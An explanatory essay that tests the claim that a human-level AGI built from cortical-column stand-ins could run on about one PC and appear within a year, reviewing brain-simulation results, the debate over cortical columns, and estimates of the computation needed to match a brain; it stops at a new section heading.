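# Hardware for a human-level AGI: could it fit in one server rack and be built within a year?

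## The claim and the terms needed to test it

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means a computer system that can do the full range of human intellectual work. People who estimate how much hardware it would need tend to start from the human brain, the only existing example of a system that can do that work. Their estimates differ by a factor of thousands. Much of the disagreement is about whether a builder has to copy every cell or only what groups of cells do.

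A neuron is a cell that receives signals from other neurons and occasionally sends one of its own, a brief electrical pulse called a spike. Spikes pass between neurons at junctions called synapses, of which a human brain has roughly 100 trillion. Synapses grow stronger or weaker as a person learns, so they store memories as well as transmit signals.

Neurons in the cortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain, are arranged in vertical groups. About 100 neurons form a minicolumn, a thin strand that spans the sheet's thickness, and about 100 adjacent minicolumns form a cortical column of roughly 10,000 neurons. In *Reverse Engineering the Brain*, a 2008 paper from the US standards institute NIST, Albus estimated that the cortex has about a million columns, assuming a total area of about 2,000 square centimetres and 0.2 square millimetres per column.

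Some people draw a bold conclusion from this structure. Their claim has three parts:

1. Engineers can build a human-level AGI from units that each do what a cortical column does, without simulating the neurons inside.
2. The finished system would run on hardware within a factor of ten of a present-day PC or server.
3. So it could appear soon after someone knows how to build it, perhaps within a year.

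Albus gave a usable test of whether an engineered unit can "do what a column does". Given the same input, the unit should produce statistically the same output as the biological column. Any program that passes this test is a column-level model, however it works internally. The easiest kind to reason about is a stand-in network, a small neural network (a program made of many weighted sums, with weights that training adjusts) that takes the place of one column. A million of these would be connected together.

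The first part of the claim is only that columns would be enough. In a reply printed with the book version of Loosemore and Goertzel's *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*, the futurist Peter Bishop pointed out that an AGI might work on a quite different plan. A failure of the column idea therefore wouldn't show that AGI needs a huge machine. The "so" in the third part still needs an argument, because cheap hardware removes only one cause of delay, the wait for a big enough computer.

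### Measuring a computer

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one addition or multiplication of numbers with a fractional part, and FLOP/s is how many a machine does each second. The figures are so large that people write them as powers of ten and compare them by orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. The second part of the claim therefore allows an error of one order of magnitude.

Steven Byrnes, an AGI safety researcher, used a high-end gaming PC from January 2023 as the yardstick in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023). Its graphics card, an Nvidia RTX 4090, can do about 8.3 × 10^13 FLOP/s. Ten times that is a little over 8 × 10^14 FLOP/s.

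Such figures are peak speeds. A commenter on Byrnes's post objected that the card reaches its advertised speed only when it multiplies large, full tables of numbers, whereas very few synapses in a brain are passing a spike at any instant. This is a serious problem for simulating neurons one at a time. It probably matters less for stand-in networks, because neural networks mostly multiply tables of numbers.

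Besides arithmetic speed, a machine can also run short of memory, which is how many bytes it can hold, or memory bandwidth, which is how many bytes per second the processor can read from that memory. The RTX 4090 reads about 1,000 gigabytes a second, so a program that has to go through 10 gigabytes of memory at every step can take at most about 100 steps a second, however fast the card multiplies. The card can do about 80 operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte, so a program that uses each number only once leaves the processor idle most of the time. Brains avoid this problem because a synapse stores information and computes with it in the same place.

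Albus also suspected that communication between the units could be a bigger obstacle than the calculation, because each unit's output has to reach other units before the next step begins.

### Running, training and inventing

"How much hardware does AGI need?" sounds like one question. It runs together three costs that don't even come in the same units.

Running a finished system requires a certain rate of computation, measured in FLOP/s, which the machine must sustain for as long as the system thinks. Training, the process by which the system learns before anyone uses it, requires a total number of FLOP, which a builder can perform quickly on a large machine or slowly on a small one. A machine doing 10^14 FLOP/s performs about 3 × 10^21 FLOP in a year. Inventing the system takes researchers, failed experiments and years, and nobody has a good way of converting those into FLOP.

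The second part of the claim concerns only running an AGI. In *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2020) estimated the computing power needed to match a brain, but cautioned that such a number settles little by itself. An AGI also requires the right software, which might be very hard to create, and the data and hardware to train it. Training involves running the system a great many times.

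The ratio of the computation needed to train an AGI to that needed to run it for a year is very uncertain. Byrnes observed that raising a newborn to be a competent 20-year-old engineer takes about 20 times as much brain computation as one year of that engineer's work. For AI systems, Byrnes cited a corresponding figure from Holden Karnofsky of several hundred million, which is seven orders of magnitude higher and was apparently extrapolated from language models. If the lower ratio holds for AGI, anyone who can run the system on a PC can also train it on a modest number of PCs, whereas under the higher ratio, training might take an enormous data centre even if the finished system runs on a PC. The second part of the claim would be true in either case, but the assessment of the third would differ greatly.

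Byrnes put a 75% probability on one gaming PC of January 2023 being enough for human-level AGI at human speed, which is a very strong form of the second part of the claim. But that estimate is for the hardware needed three years after it becomes widely known how to make such an AGI, with those years spent making the program more efficient. The third part of the claim is about the first system, or something close to it, and first versions of programs are often wasteful. A supporter of the claim therefore can't combine the hardware figure from year three with the arrival date from year one. Byrnes does argue that the first AGI need not fill one of the world's largest computer clusters, because people do far more tinkering on small clusters than on giant ones. This makes a small first system possible, but it isn't an estimate of that system's size.

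### What counts as human-level

The lowest bar in use is a household helper. Loosemore and Goertzel, two AGI researchers writing in 2011, gave "a general household factotum" as an example of the bare minimum for an AGI, but considered it too low for their purpose. They wanted a system that could compete with the best human minds, work at an AGI laboratory and improve its own design. Byrnes similarly asked for a system that could invent new science and technology at the level of John von Neumann, the twentieth-century mathematician. A competent professional, such as the engineer in Byrnes's comparison, falls between these bars. This is the plainest reading of "the full range of human intellectual work", if the phrase means doing all of it to an ordinary working standard.

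A hardware estimate based on counting cortical columns barely changes with the level of human ability the AGI must match. The helper, the engineer and von Neumann all have roughly the same number of columns, so a machine with one unit per column would be about the same size for each of them. The level chosen does affect how hard the system is to invent and which existing AI models make a fair comparison.

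A lower bar for AGI could even raise the hardware estimate. When Byrnes wrote, the median forecast from 108 people on the forecasting site Metaculus was 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s for an AGI at parity with humans, measured five years after its first demonstration. Byrnes's own figure, meant as a cautious upper limit, was 10^14 FLOP/s, some 3,000 times lower. One explanation, which Byrnes offered as speculation, is that the Metaculus test set a much lower bar. A far bigger version of 2023's language models might pass such a test by brute force, which would take a vast machine. Reaching von Neumann's level would require new ideas, on this view, and those ideas might reduce the computing power needed. If so, the two estimates are for different kinds of machine.

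The definition of "human-level" must also specify speed, because a system that thinks at a fifth of human speed needs about a fifth of the FLOP/s. In his more confident forecast, Byrnes gave an 85% chance that a gaming PC on sale in 2033 could run human-level AGI at 20% of human speed or better.

### Where the claim comes from

The three-part claim seems to have no single author. An early version of all three parts appears in *The Neocortical Column is the keystone to Singularity*, a forum post from around 2005 by a user called Bascule. The post responded to the Blue Brain Project, which was setting out to simulate a column cell by cell on one of the fastest supercomputers in the world. Bascule expected the simulation to yield a mathematical model of what a column does, after which the computing needs would fall drastically. Bascule thought a home PC of the day could probably run tens of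 thousands of columns in real time, and that a "Singularity", meaning a runaway change in technology and society, might follow within a decade.

Bascule gave no calculation, but the guess is specific enough to check against the claim. If a cortex has a million columns and each PC handles tens of thousands, a whole cortex would take between ten and a hundred PCs, which is rather more than "within a factor of ten" of one PC. The guess also refers to a decade, while the claim specifies a year.

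Albus did the arithmetic in 2008. A supercomputer of the time did about 3 × 10^14 FLOP/s. Divided among a million column units, that is 3 × 10^8 FLOP/s each, or 1.5 million operations per step at 200 steps a second. Albus judged this adequate for what the units would do, and thought that a laptop equal to the human brain might eventually be possible. Albus's slides from about 2010, *An Engineering Perspective on Reverse Engineering the Brain*, put the laptop some 20 years away.

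Albus's figure deserves some suspicion. It starts from the machine that happened to exist, divides by the number of columns, and finds the share big enough. That makes it a budget, and nobody had shown what a column requires. But if the budget is right, the second part of the claim has already come true, because 3 × 10^14 FLOP/s is about what four RTX 4090 cards can do. (The match is loose, since supercomputer ratings usually count more precise arithmetic.)

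*yay brains* (2009), a blog post from the following year, shows how much the hardware estimate depends on what is copied. It reported that Blue Brain had simulated a column on a supercomputer, and put the number of columns in a human brain at about 2 million. By that reckoning a brain needs 2 million supercomputers, whereas Albus's estimate was one. The machines were not identical and the column counts differ by a factor of two, but the gap is still about six orders of magnitude, nearly all of it because Blue Brain copied a column's cells and Albus copied only its function. The blogger hoped that computers would close the gap in 10 to 15 years, which would have required their power to double every six to nine months.

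The best-known statement of the distinction between a large first AGI and a small one dates from 2011. On 19 January, the futurist Anders Sandberg asked the Extropy email list, a forum about the far future of technology, what would limit how fast intelligence could amplify itself. One of the seven candidates was "Hardware demands vs. available hardware". Loosemore and Goertzel answered that the first human-level AGI would need either a supercomputer or "much less", and that the difference would determine how fast anyone could copy it. They thought it quite possible that the requirements would be modest.

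That essay never mentions columns, though people sometimes trace the column claim to it. It also gives no figure for "much less". Its closest remark, made in passing, is about a system that replicates the brain's high-level functions without emulating the whole brain. It doesn't address whether anyone can build an AGI or how long that would take, which is all the third part of the claim is about. The column idea has had a following elsewhere. In *AGI*, a thread on the forum of Numenta, a company that models the cortex in software, one participant described the approach as a bet that software replicating cortical columns will produce AGI, even if nobody ever works out the levels beneath.

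There is a natural order for testing that bet and the hardware and timing claims that rest on it. The first step is to choose what to reproduce, since that choice can change the total a millionfold. The next is to estimate the calculations needed per second, then the memory and how fast a processor must read it, and then to compare the totals with a real PC or server rack. Existing AI models provide a check that doesn't depend on neuroscience. Training comes after that, because the computation it requires is some multiple of the computation required to run the system. The time needed to build the system comes last because it depends on all the rest.

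## Choosing what to reproduce: neurons, columns or only their function

A builder who models an AGI on the brain has to decide how much of the brain to copy. At one extreme, a simulation could follow every molecule, though nobody seriously proposes that as a route to AGI. At the other, a program could do the brain's intellectual work by an entirely different method. Several levels of detail lie in between. Anyone who moves down a row in this table is betting that the same work can be done without the detail left out.

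| Level | What the program tracks | What it leaves out | Units in a human cortex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecules | Proteins, ions and their reactions | Almost nothing | Far too many to simulate |
| Neuron compartments | The voltage in hundreds of small pieces of each neuron | Most of the chemistry | Trillions |
| Simple neurons | One voltage per neuron, its spikes and its synapses | The neuron's shape and any computing in its branches | 16 billion |
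| Minicolumns | Signals into and out of a strand of about 100 neurons | The single neurons and the wiring among them | 160 million |
| Columns | Signals into and out of a patch of about 10,000 neurons | The minicolumns as well | 1.6 million |
| Function alone | Whatever the builder chooses | The brain's whole plan | None |

Chess gives an idea of how much less hardware the approach in the bottom row might need. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes quotes the AI researcher Paul Christiano as saying that a program with a "brain" much smaller than an insect's can play chess much better than a human. Byrnes checked this and found it plausible, because the program's neural network probably has fewer than 50 million adjustable numbers, while a honeybee has perhaps a billion synapses. Christiano thought that science makes better use of a human brain than chess does, but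 was unsure how much better.

Language models also belong in the bottom row, since no part of them corresponds to a column. People who favour columns want something in between. They would keep the brain's overall plan, which evidently works, but replace its parts with ones that need less hardware.

### What a column is

In the mid-1950s the physiologist Vernon Mountcastle lowered fine electrodes into the part of a cat's cortex that handles touch. Neurons lying one above another responded to similar stimuli, but the responses changed abruptly about every half millimetre from side to side. Mountcastle introduced the term "cortical column" to connect these recordings with vertical bands of cells visible under a microscope (Haueis and Margulies, 2026, *Developing Concepts for Neuroscience*). David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel later used the idea in their Nobel Prize-winning work on vision. In a cat's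 visual cortex, the neurons in one column respond most strongly to edges at a particular angle, and those in the next column to edges at a slightly different angle.

The cortex is a little over two millimetres thick and has six layers. In a standard wiring diagram, signals from the thalamus, a relay deep in the brain, enter at layer 4, which passes them to layers 2 and 3. Those layers exchange signals with layer 5, which sends output to layer 6 and to structures below the cortex. A column is appealing as a unit largely because it cuts through all six layers and so contains a complete route from input to output. *Columnar connectome*, a paper that treats columns as the cortex's basic processing units, describes a column as tens of thousands of neurons that differ in function but share a preference, so that a single stimulus can excite them together.

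Mountcastle later proposed the minicolumn as a smaller unit, on the grounds that its neurons connect more strongly up and down than sideways.

The human cortex has about 16 billion neurons, which makes 1.6 million columns of 10,000 neurons each, or 160 million minicolumns of 100. The size of a column is uncertain. In *Human-level software crossover date*, a mailing-list post, Yudkowsky (2001) started from 20 billion neurons and put 40,000 in each column, which gave only 500,000 columns but 200 million minicolumns. An encyclopedia entry quoted in the post gives a column's width as 0.4 to 1 millimetre, a sixfold range in area. Albus's figure is one million columns and the figure in *yay brains* is two million, so published counts range from 500,000 to two million, a factor of four. That is tolerable in an estimate that allows a factor of ten, but it uses up a good part of the allowance.

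### Whether every column does the same thing

The number of columns helps set the size of the machine, and how much they vary determines how much a builder has to work out first. If all columns use one algorithm, a builder who understands one column understands much of the cortex.

Mountcastle came to see the column as an "elementary unit of organization" for the whole cortex, according to *The life of the cortical column*, a history of the idea. In *The Basic Uniformity in Structure of the Neocortex*, Rockel, Hiorns and Powell (1980) argued from anatomy that the cortex has a common structure, though they acknowledged that neurons sit close together in the visual cortex and far apart in the motor cortex. Numenta's founder Jeff Hawkins and his colleagues went further in *A Theory of How Columns in the Neocortex Enable Learning* (2017), arguing that the cortex's complicated circuitry is so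 similar across regions that a single "canonical circuit" probably underlies everything the cortex does. They also conceded that assigning any function to columns remained controversial.

Two years later Hawkins's group proposed such a function in *A Framework for Intelligence and Cortical Function Based on Grid Cells* (2019), which sets out the Thousand Brains Theory. In this theory, every column learns complete models of objects. As a finger or an eye moves over a cup, the column combines each sensation with its location on the cup to build a model of the whole. Many columns learn their own models of the same cup. On the usual view, by contrast, the first region of cortex to receive a signal detects simple features, the next combines them, and only a region several steps later recognises the cup. The Thousand Brains Project, which grew out of Numenta, is writing software based on the Thousand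 Brains Theory.

This theory supports the hardware claim less than it first seems to. Under this theory, a builder has only one algorithm to find, but each column is a learning system with its own store of objects, which is harder to replace with something tiny than a simple edge detector would be.

Mountcastle's own later summary, *The columnar organization of the neocortex* (1997), was more guarded. He wrote that modules share a basic design within each large structure of the brain, but may differ between structures in their cells, their connections and even how they process signals. Byrnes takes a middle position. He thinks the brain contains some finely tuned complexity, but mostly of the sort that AI programmers handle as settings and network layout, and that a small team might work it out by trial and error.

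In 2005, the visual neuroscientists Jonathan Horton and Daniel Adams published the best-known criticism of the column, reporting "the disappointing realization that the column may have no function". Much of their evidence came from comparing species. Rats and squirrels have neurons that respond very selectively to the angle of an edge, yet they lack the orientation columns found in cats and monkeys. Guinea pigs have barrels, the column-like clusters of cells that process signals from whiskers, but don't sweep their whiskers to feel things, while cats and beavers have whiskers but no barrels. About 30% of the squirrel monkeys examined lacked ocular dominance columns, which are patches of cells that favour one eye.

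Haueis and Margulies add two more problems that decades of better methods haven't solved. The first is that many cortical areas don't respond in a columnar way. In the primary auditory cortex, for instance, maps of different sound features often occupy particular layers rather than running through the cortex's full depth. The second is that columns have no visible edges. Nuno da Costa and Kevan Martin remarked in *Whose cortical column would that be?* (2010) that no one had "seen" the anatomy of a column. Haueis and Margulies conclude that neuroscientists have good reason to stop treating the column as the cortex's building block, though the word may still be useful for other purposes.

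This weakens the hardware claim less than one might expect, because a builder doesn't need natural boundaries and can lay an arbitrary grid over the cortex and ask what each square does. Da Costa and Martin favoured another building block, the "canonical microcircuit", a pattern of connections between types of neuron that repeats across the cortex without any fixed edges. A program could use that pattern just as well if it is the same everywhere, but whether it holds across all mammals is still an open question.

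The missing edges do matter for communication. In one set of tracings from a cat's visual cortex, about 90% of the synapses connected to neurons more than 100 micrometres outside the minicolumn. A stand-in for a minicolumn would therefore exchange most of its signals with other units, and Albus's worry about communication would apply in full. In *The Cortical Column*, a thread on its forum about Horton and Adams's paper, Numenta replied that the word "column" is ambiguous, that minicolumns are what matter, and that larger columns emerge from them. The tracings weaken this reply because they cast the most doubt on the isolation of the minicolumn.

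Horton and Adams thought that understanding the cortex would take a painstaking description of the circuits peculiar to each area. Anatomists traditionally recognise about 52 areas in each hemisphere. If each one needs its own design, the machine might be no bigger, but it would take longer to build, because its builders would have about 50 problems to solve where Hawkins expects one.

The cortex is also only part of the brain. The cerebellum, at the back of the head, has more neurons than the cortex, so leaving it out needs some justification. Byrnes regards it as a huge workaround for slow nerve signals, and thinks a computer wouldn't need it. He thinks the thalamus and the striatum do hold learned information that an AGI would need, but are comparatively small. (The striatum is the main entrance to the basal ganglia, which help to choose actions and learn from reward.) Small parts can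 still be essential. *The Thalamus as a Blackboard for Perception and Planning* suggests that the thalamus might combine the overlapping models held in different columns and resolve conflicts between them, but calls the topic unsettled. If something like this is right, a builder with a perfect model of one column would still have to find out how the brain combines the models in a million columns and resolves their conflicts.

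In April 2025 the MICrONS consortium published a wiring map of about a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, with more than 200,000 cells and roughly 500 million synapses, and recordings of some 75,000 of the neurons as the animal watched films. Neurons that responded to similar things were more likely to connect, and this held across layers and areas. Such a general rule is encouraging for the idea that the cortex uses one algorithm. It gives little support to columns, however, because it depends on what a neuron responds to and not just on where it sits, and mice lack orientation columns.

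### What it costs to keep the detail

In 2005, the Blue Brain Project in Switzerland began working with IBM on a compartment-level simulation of a cortical column. It was meant to run 10,000 neurons with realistic branching shapes and between 10 million and 100 million synapses in real time, on a computer that did 2.28 × 10^13 FLOP/s. A single RTX 4090 gaming card is now rated at more than three times that speed. But a human cortex has 1.6 million columns, and simulating them all with the same computing power per column would take about 3.6 × 10^19 FLOP/s, or some 440,000 of those cards.

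Twenty years later a Japanese and American team simulated an entire mouse cortex on Fugaku, one of the world's fastest supercomputers. *One of World's Most Detailed Virtual Brain Simulations* (University of Electro-Communications, 2025) reports that the model had almost ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses in 86 connected regions, and that Fugaku has 158,976 nodes (separate computers working together). The model divided each neuron into hundreds of compartments. At full scale, simulating one second of brain activity took up to 32 seconds, Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute told GeekWire (2025). He considered this fast because simulations in such detail often run thousands of times slower than real time.

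A human cortex has nearly 1,800 times as many neurons as the nine million in the model. If the computation needed rises in proportion, real-time simulation would take about 57,000 Fugakus, or around 2.5 × 10^22 FLOP/s. This estimate is crude because it uses the machine's peak speed and assumes the same efficiency at every size. Arkhipov thought that a model of a whole macaque brain, with six billion neurons, could fit on one Fugaku, but a model that fits in memory may still run slowly.

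The model still left out a good deal. Its neurons followed a "perisomatic" design, according to the website of Neulite, the simulator the team used. This design concentrates the active electrical machinery around the cell body and treats the branches as passive cable. The simulated synapses also didn't change with experience, so the cortex couldn't learn. Arkhipov said the model also lacked a detailed representation of sensory input and the effects of neuromodulators, chemicals that adjust how whole groups of neurons behave. He warned that a simulation can run successfully and still be incomplete or wrong.

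Dropping the compartments makes an enormous difference. Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs*, simulated simple neurons in 32 vision-related areas of a macaque's cortex, taking one square millimetre from each. The model had 4.13 million neurons and 24.2 billion synapses, nearly as many synapses as the Fugaku mouse. It ran on just 32 Nvidia V100 graphics processors, a design from 2017, and was about 15 times slower than real time. A V100 does about 1.5 × 10^13 FLOP/s at its peak, so each simulated neuron cost nearly a thousand times less computing power than one on Fugaku. (The two ratings aren't strictly comparable, and neither program keeps its processors fully busy.)

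Golosio and colleagues could fit only one cortical area in each processor's memory, and they describe passing spikes between machines, rather than calculation, as the chief bottleneck in large simulations of this type. At their rate, simulating a human cortex at a fifteenth of its natural speed would take about 124,000 such processors.

The same method may soon reach human scale. Golosio and colleagues calculated that JUPITER, a European supercomputer at Jülich in Germany, could hold 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses. Their evidence for the largest networks came from trial constructions, in which a few processors each built their share of a network and the rest was left unbuilt. The actual simulations used at most 1,024 processors. Futurism's *Computer Brain* reported on the plan for a full run and quoted Markus Diesmann, one of the team, as saying that large networks can do "qualitatively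 different things than small ones". It also quoted a sceptical mathematician at the University of Sussex, who said that "we can't actually build brains".

Some simulators save memory at this level by leaving out other details. The Digital Brain project, for example, has simulated up to ten billion neurons on thousands of graphics processors without storing individual synapses. But if memories are in the synapses, this method is poorly suited to a system that needs to retain knowledge.

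### Why a column might cost much less than its neurons

A laptop can multiply two numbers directly in a few clock cycles. It could also get the answer by simulating the thousands of transistors and wires in a pocket calculator's chip. Byrnes compares simulating the brain's neurons to simulating the calculator. If a programmer understood what the neurons were accomplishing, the computer could do that directly. He thinks this might save a factor of about 100, though he says he gives the number "without justification".

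In December 2025 Byrnes added an example with actual speeds. The Super Nintendo, a games console from 1990, ran at about 3 megahertz. In the 1990s a 25-megahertz PC could play its games well through an emulator, a program that imitates another machine, with a few patches for particular games. A programmer who later tried to imitate the console with complete accuracy struggled to reach full speed on a 3-gigahertz PC, which had a clock speed 120 times as high. Simulating individual transistors took far more computing power still. As of 2011, no PC could simulate the circuits of *Pong*, an arcade game from 1972, fast enough to play.

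The match between 120 and Byrnes's 100 is a coincidence, and games consoles are no evidence about brains. Engineers designed the calculator to multiply, so everyone knows what the short program has to do. Similarly, the people who wrote the rough emulators could see when a game went wrong and patch it. But nobody has a comparable description of what a column is for, and someone who didn't know that a calculator multiplied would have to simulate its transistors.

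Byrnes thinks the most likely way for his estimate to be badly wrong is that AI researchers will miss some principle that saves the brain many orders of magnitude of computation, and will compensate by building a much larger system. A system that copied only the brain's function would then need more computation than the brain, and more hardware than a brain-like system. He considers it much less likely that the first AGI will be an unnecessarily detailed brain simulation that stays inefficient, because within three years somebody would probably notice which part of the simulation was essential.

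### The missing demonstration

Nobody has yet shown a column-level model that does what a column does, so we can only hope that modelling columns would save computing resources. The resources needed for detailed simulation have been measured.

Bennett (2020), in *An Attempt at a Unified Theory of the Neocortical Microcircuit*, accepted that columns have largely identical circuitry and listed three things the leading models of them hadn't explained: how the circuits learn sequences with delays between the items, how networks of columns coordinate their timing precisely, and how attention changes the processing of sensations. Bennett offered a theory covering all three, but turning a theory that explains known observations into a program that can replace a column would still take more work.

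Artificial networks have come closer to a working replacement. *Brain-AI convergence*, a review from June 2026, describes how researchers use convolutional networks, a type of neural network developed for images, to approximate local circuits in the cortex. The MICrONS project trained a network on recordings from mouse visual cortex, and it could predict the neurons' responses even to kinds of images that weren't in its training data. This partly meets Albus's test of matching a column's output. However, the network received the images themselves rather than the signals that reach a column from the rest of the brain, and it dealt only with vision.

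Learning makes the test harder, because a column's output next year depends on what the animal experiences in the meantime. A network that matches today's column exactly but has fixed weights will match it less and less as the animal learns. Albus's test would have to run for weeks or months to detect this, and the stand-in would have to change as the tissue does. For an AGI meant to learn unfamiliar work, how a column learns probably matters more than its exact output on any one day.

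### A small network in place of each column

The most specific proposal for replacing columns comes from an online forum, where one participant suggested substituting a small transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, for each column. It would have 10,000 or perhaps 100,000 parameters (adjustable weights), though the participant put a question mark after each number. The participant expected it to achieve 80 to 90% of the column's effective capacity with fewer resources than a more faithful simulation, but gave no measurements to support either the size or the percentage.

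This compression is drastic. If nearly all of the brain's 100 trillion synapses were in the cortex, each column would have about 60 million of them, which is 600 to 6,000 times the number of parameters in its replacement. Yudkowsky's 2001 guess was even more drastic. It equated one round of a minicolumn's work with about 20 computer instructions, though the same post said that comparisons between brain hardware and AI hardware "are not of much use". Such guesses can differ enormously, and no one can tell which are wrong because there is no column-level model to check them against.

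The forum participant thought the networks themselves were easy and the difficulty lay in the rules for connecting them. Long-range links looked manageable because there are few of them. One estimate from brain scans puts the median at about 6,200 nerve fibres between two areas in the same hemisphere. Short-range links are far more numerous, and the proposal gave no figure for them. A builder would need that figure to work out how much data the million or so networks must exchange at every step.

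It is also unclear which unit each network is meant to replace. The participant first said that microcolumns, another name for minicolumns, behave in a stereotyped way that a computer can imitate, and then assigned the transformer to each "cortical column". Taken literally, this calls for 1.6 million networks. But the argument was about microcolumns, and 100,000 parameters would compress a microcolumn's roughly 600,000 synapses much less severely than a whole column's. If each network replaces a microcolumn, a cortex needs 160 million networks. Because the size of each network is also uncertain, the whole system could have anywhere from 16 billion to 16 trillion parameters.

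## Estimating how much calculation is needed

A brain has no FLOP/s rating because it doesn't work by multiplying numbers. People instead estimate a speed at which a computer with the right program could do everything the brain does. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, made such estimates by four methods after consulting more than 30 experts. He concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough, and gave less than a 10% chance that more than 10^21, a million times as much, is needed. He also warned that the experts who agreed to talk to him may lean towards low estimates.

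An amount of calculation that is enough may be far more than the minimum. Carlsmith compares estimating it to counting the bricks in an old bridge before building a new one. That many bricks will certainly be enough, but a better design might use far fewer. Supporters of column-level models hope for a better design, so they expect to need less calculation than any neuron-by-neuron estimate for the brain.

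### Counting spikes

Carlsmith put most weight on the mechanistic method, which adds up the brain's signals and sets a price in FLOP on each. Its premise is that events inside a cell affect the brain's work only through the signals the cell sends to other cells. A program that gets those signals right can ignore everything else in the cell. The main part of the sum is one line:

FLOP/s = number of synapses × spikes reaching each synapse per second × FLOP per spike

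He used ranges of 10^14 to 10^15 synapses and 0.1 to 1 spikes per second. The spike rate is well below the 10 or 100 per second in many older estimates because spikes take a lot of energy. Peter Lennie calculated in 2003 that neurons in the cortex average about 0.16 spikes per second, and that an average of 1.8 would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. Multiplying the two ranges gives 10^13 to 10^15 spikes arriving at synapses every second.

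The calculation needed for each spike depends on how much of the synapse's behaviour matters. In the simplest model, a spike raises or lowers the receiving neuron's voltage by a fixed amount, which a computer can imitate with one addition, or 1 FLOP. In 2010, the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar allowed 40 FLOP for the way each signal rises and fades over some 20 milliseconds. Carlsmith's upper figure of 100 covers this and leaves some room for the unknown. The whole product then ranges from 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

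A program must also work out when each neuron fires. The brain has only about 10^11 neurons, at least a thousand times fewer than its synapses, but the program may have to check every neuron at every time step, even when no spike has arrived. If each neuron were modeled as a simple unit like those in artificial neural networks, updated 100 times a second, this would take 10^13 FLOP/s for the whole brain. A more lifelike model by Eugene Izhikevich, which reproduces many of the firing patterns of real neurons, takes 13 FLOP per neuron per millisecond, or 10^15 FLOP/s for the whole brain. The Hodgkin-Huxley model, a classic set of equations for the currents through a neuron's membrane, takes 120 FLOP per neuron per tenth of a millisecond, or 10^17 FLOP/s. Carlsmith thinks Hodgkin-Huxley is overkill and that many computational neuroscientists would agree.

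Others think a brain simulation needs much more detail. In 2008, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated that simulating a brain as spiking neurons would take 10^18 FLOP/s, and simulating it molecule by molecule would take 10^43. At a workshop on copying whole brains into computers, most participants thought the necessary level of detail lay between spiking neurons and a simulation that tracks the cell's chemistry, which would take 10^25 FLOP/s. The participants were not a random sample, and copying somebody's brain exactly is a stricter goal than building an AGI.

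Carlsmith kept his estimate at 1 to 100 FLOP per spike even after allowing for learning, which might have added a great deal. One reason was that the usual way of training artificial networks only about doubles the computation needed to run them. The brain also signals in other ways, including through neuromodulators and glia, non-neuronal cells that respond to activity at synapses. He guessed that these add little because they are mostly slower, less precise or rarer than spikes. Glia are about as numerous as neurons, for instance, but by one estimate each uses only 3% as much energy as a neuron.

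Whether to count calculations for idle synapses is a less obvious choice, but it has a larger effect on the total. Carlsmith counts them only when a spike arrives, and a synapse that receives one spike a second is idle for 999 milliseconds out of every 1,000. A program that updates every synapse every millisecond also performs calculations during the idle time, which raises the starting figure to between 10^17 and 10^18 FLOP/s. One reader of Byrnes's post used this method, with 68 billion neurons and 1,000 connections each, and got 6.8 × 10^16.

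Actual simulations suggest that the low computing requirements estimated by counting operations per spike are hard to achieve in practice. If the 2025 simulation of simple neurons by Golosio and colleagues were scaled up to a human cortex running in real time, it would use processors with a combined peak speed of about 3 × 10^19 FLOP/s. Counting only the operations for spikes and neuron updates in the same model would give a figure at least a thousand times lower. Much of the difference is time the processors spend waiting for data, so a correct estimate of the FLOP/s needed can still be a poor guide to the hardware required.

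### Reasons to expect a lower figure

Carlsmith found the arguments for going below his range more persuasive than those for going above it. He illustrated the risk of overestimating with a computer chip, much as Byrnes did with the pocket calculator. Nvidia's V100 has about 2 × 10^10 transistors, and its clock ticks about 10^9 times a second. Counting 1 FLOP per transistor per tick gives an estimate of 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s, which is 200,000 times the roughly 10^14 FLOP/s the chip can perform. A method that starts at the wrong level could also give an estimate that is too low.

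The evidence most relevant to columns is about redundancy. Wärnberg and Kumar suggested in 2017 that about ten variables can describe the activity of a local network of thousands of neurons. Brains may use many unreliable neurons to represent one quantity dependably, while a computer can store it once. If a few dozen numbers capture most of what a column of 10,000 neurons passes on, a small network has a real chance of replacing the column. Carlsmith wrote that he would look into this first if he had more time.

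There are two reasons for caution. Laboratory animals mostly do very simple tasks, so their neurons' activity may be less varied than it could be. Even if ten numbers describe what a column is doing now, they don't include everything it has learned and might do later.

In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes argues for a low figure by keeping Carlsmith's formula but questioning each number in it. He prefers 10^14 synapses to 10^15. As far as he can tell, the higher count comes from an unexplained figure in a talk and from a calculation that rounds several numbers up and treats all neurons like the cortex's large pyramidal cells, which have thousands of synapses each. He also thinks 0.1 spikes per second is a better guess than 1, because the cells that fire fastest are small and have fewer synapses. His estimates give 10^13 to 10^14 spikes arriving at synapses each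 second.

Byrnes is comfortable assuming 1 FLOP per spike. He cites a paper in which the branches of a cortical neuron do little more than combine signals with logical ANDs and ORs, which would take much less than 1 FLOP, though he strongly suspects that the branches do other things too. So the product is at most 10^14 FLOP/s. He calls this "a very conservative upper bound" because it leaves out the reduction by a factor of perhaps 100 from his calculator comparison, and the smaller reductions from omitting irrelevant functions such as smell.

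The figure is conservative if the formula is right. Taken at face value, Byrnes's own inputs and his factor of 100 would give 10^11 to 10^12 FLOP/s, so he has allowed for an error of at least a hundredfold. But all of the allowance depends on a spike at a synapse being a simple event. If neurons do complicated work between receiving spikes and sending them, an allowance of 100 may be far too small. (The commenter who objected to using the card's peak speed accepted 10^14 spikes a second, but put the requirement on that kind of hardware at 10^17 FLOP/s.)

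### How much work one neuron does

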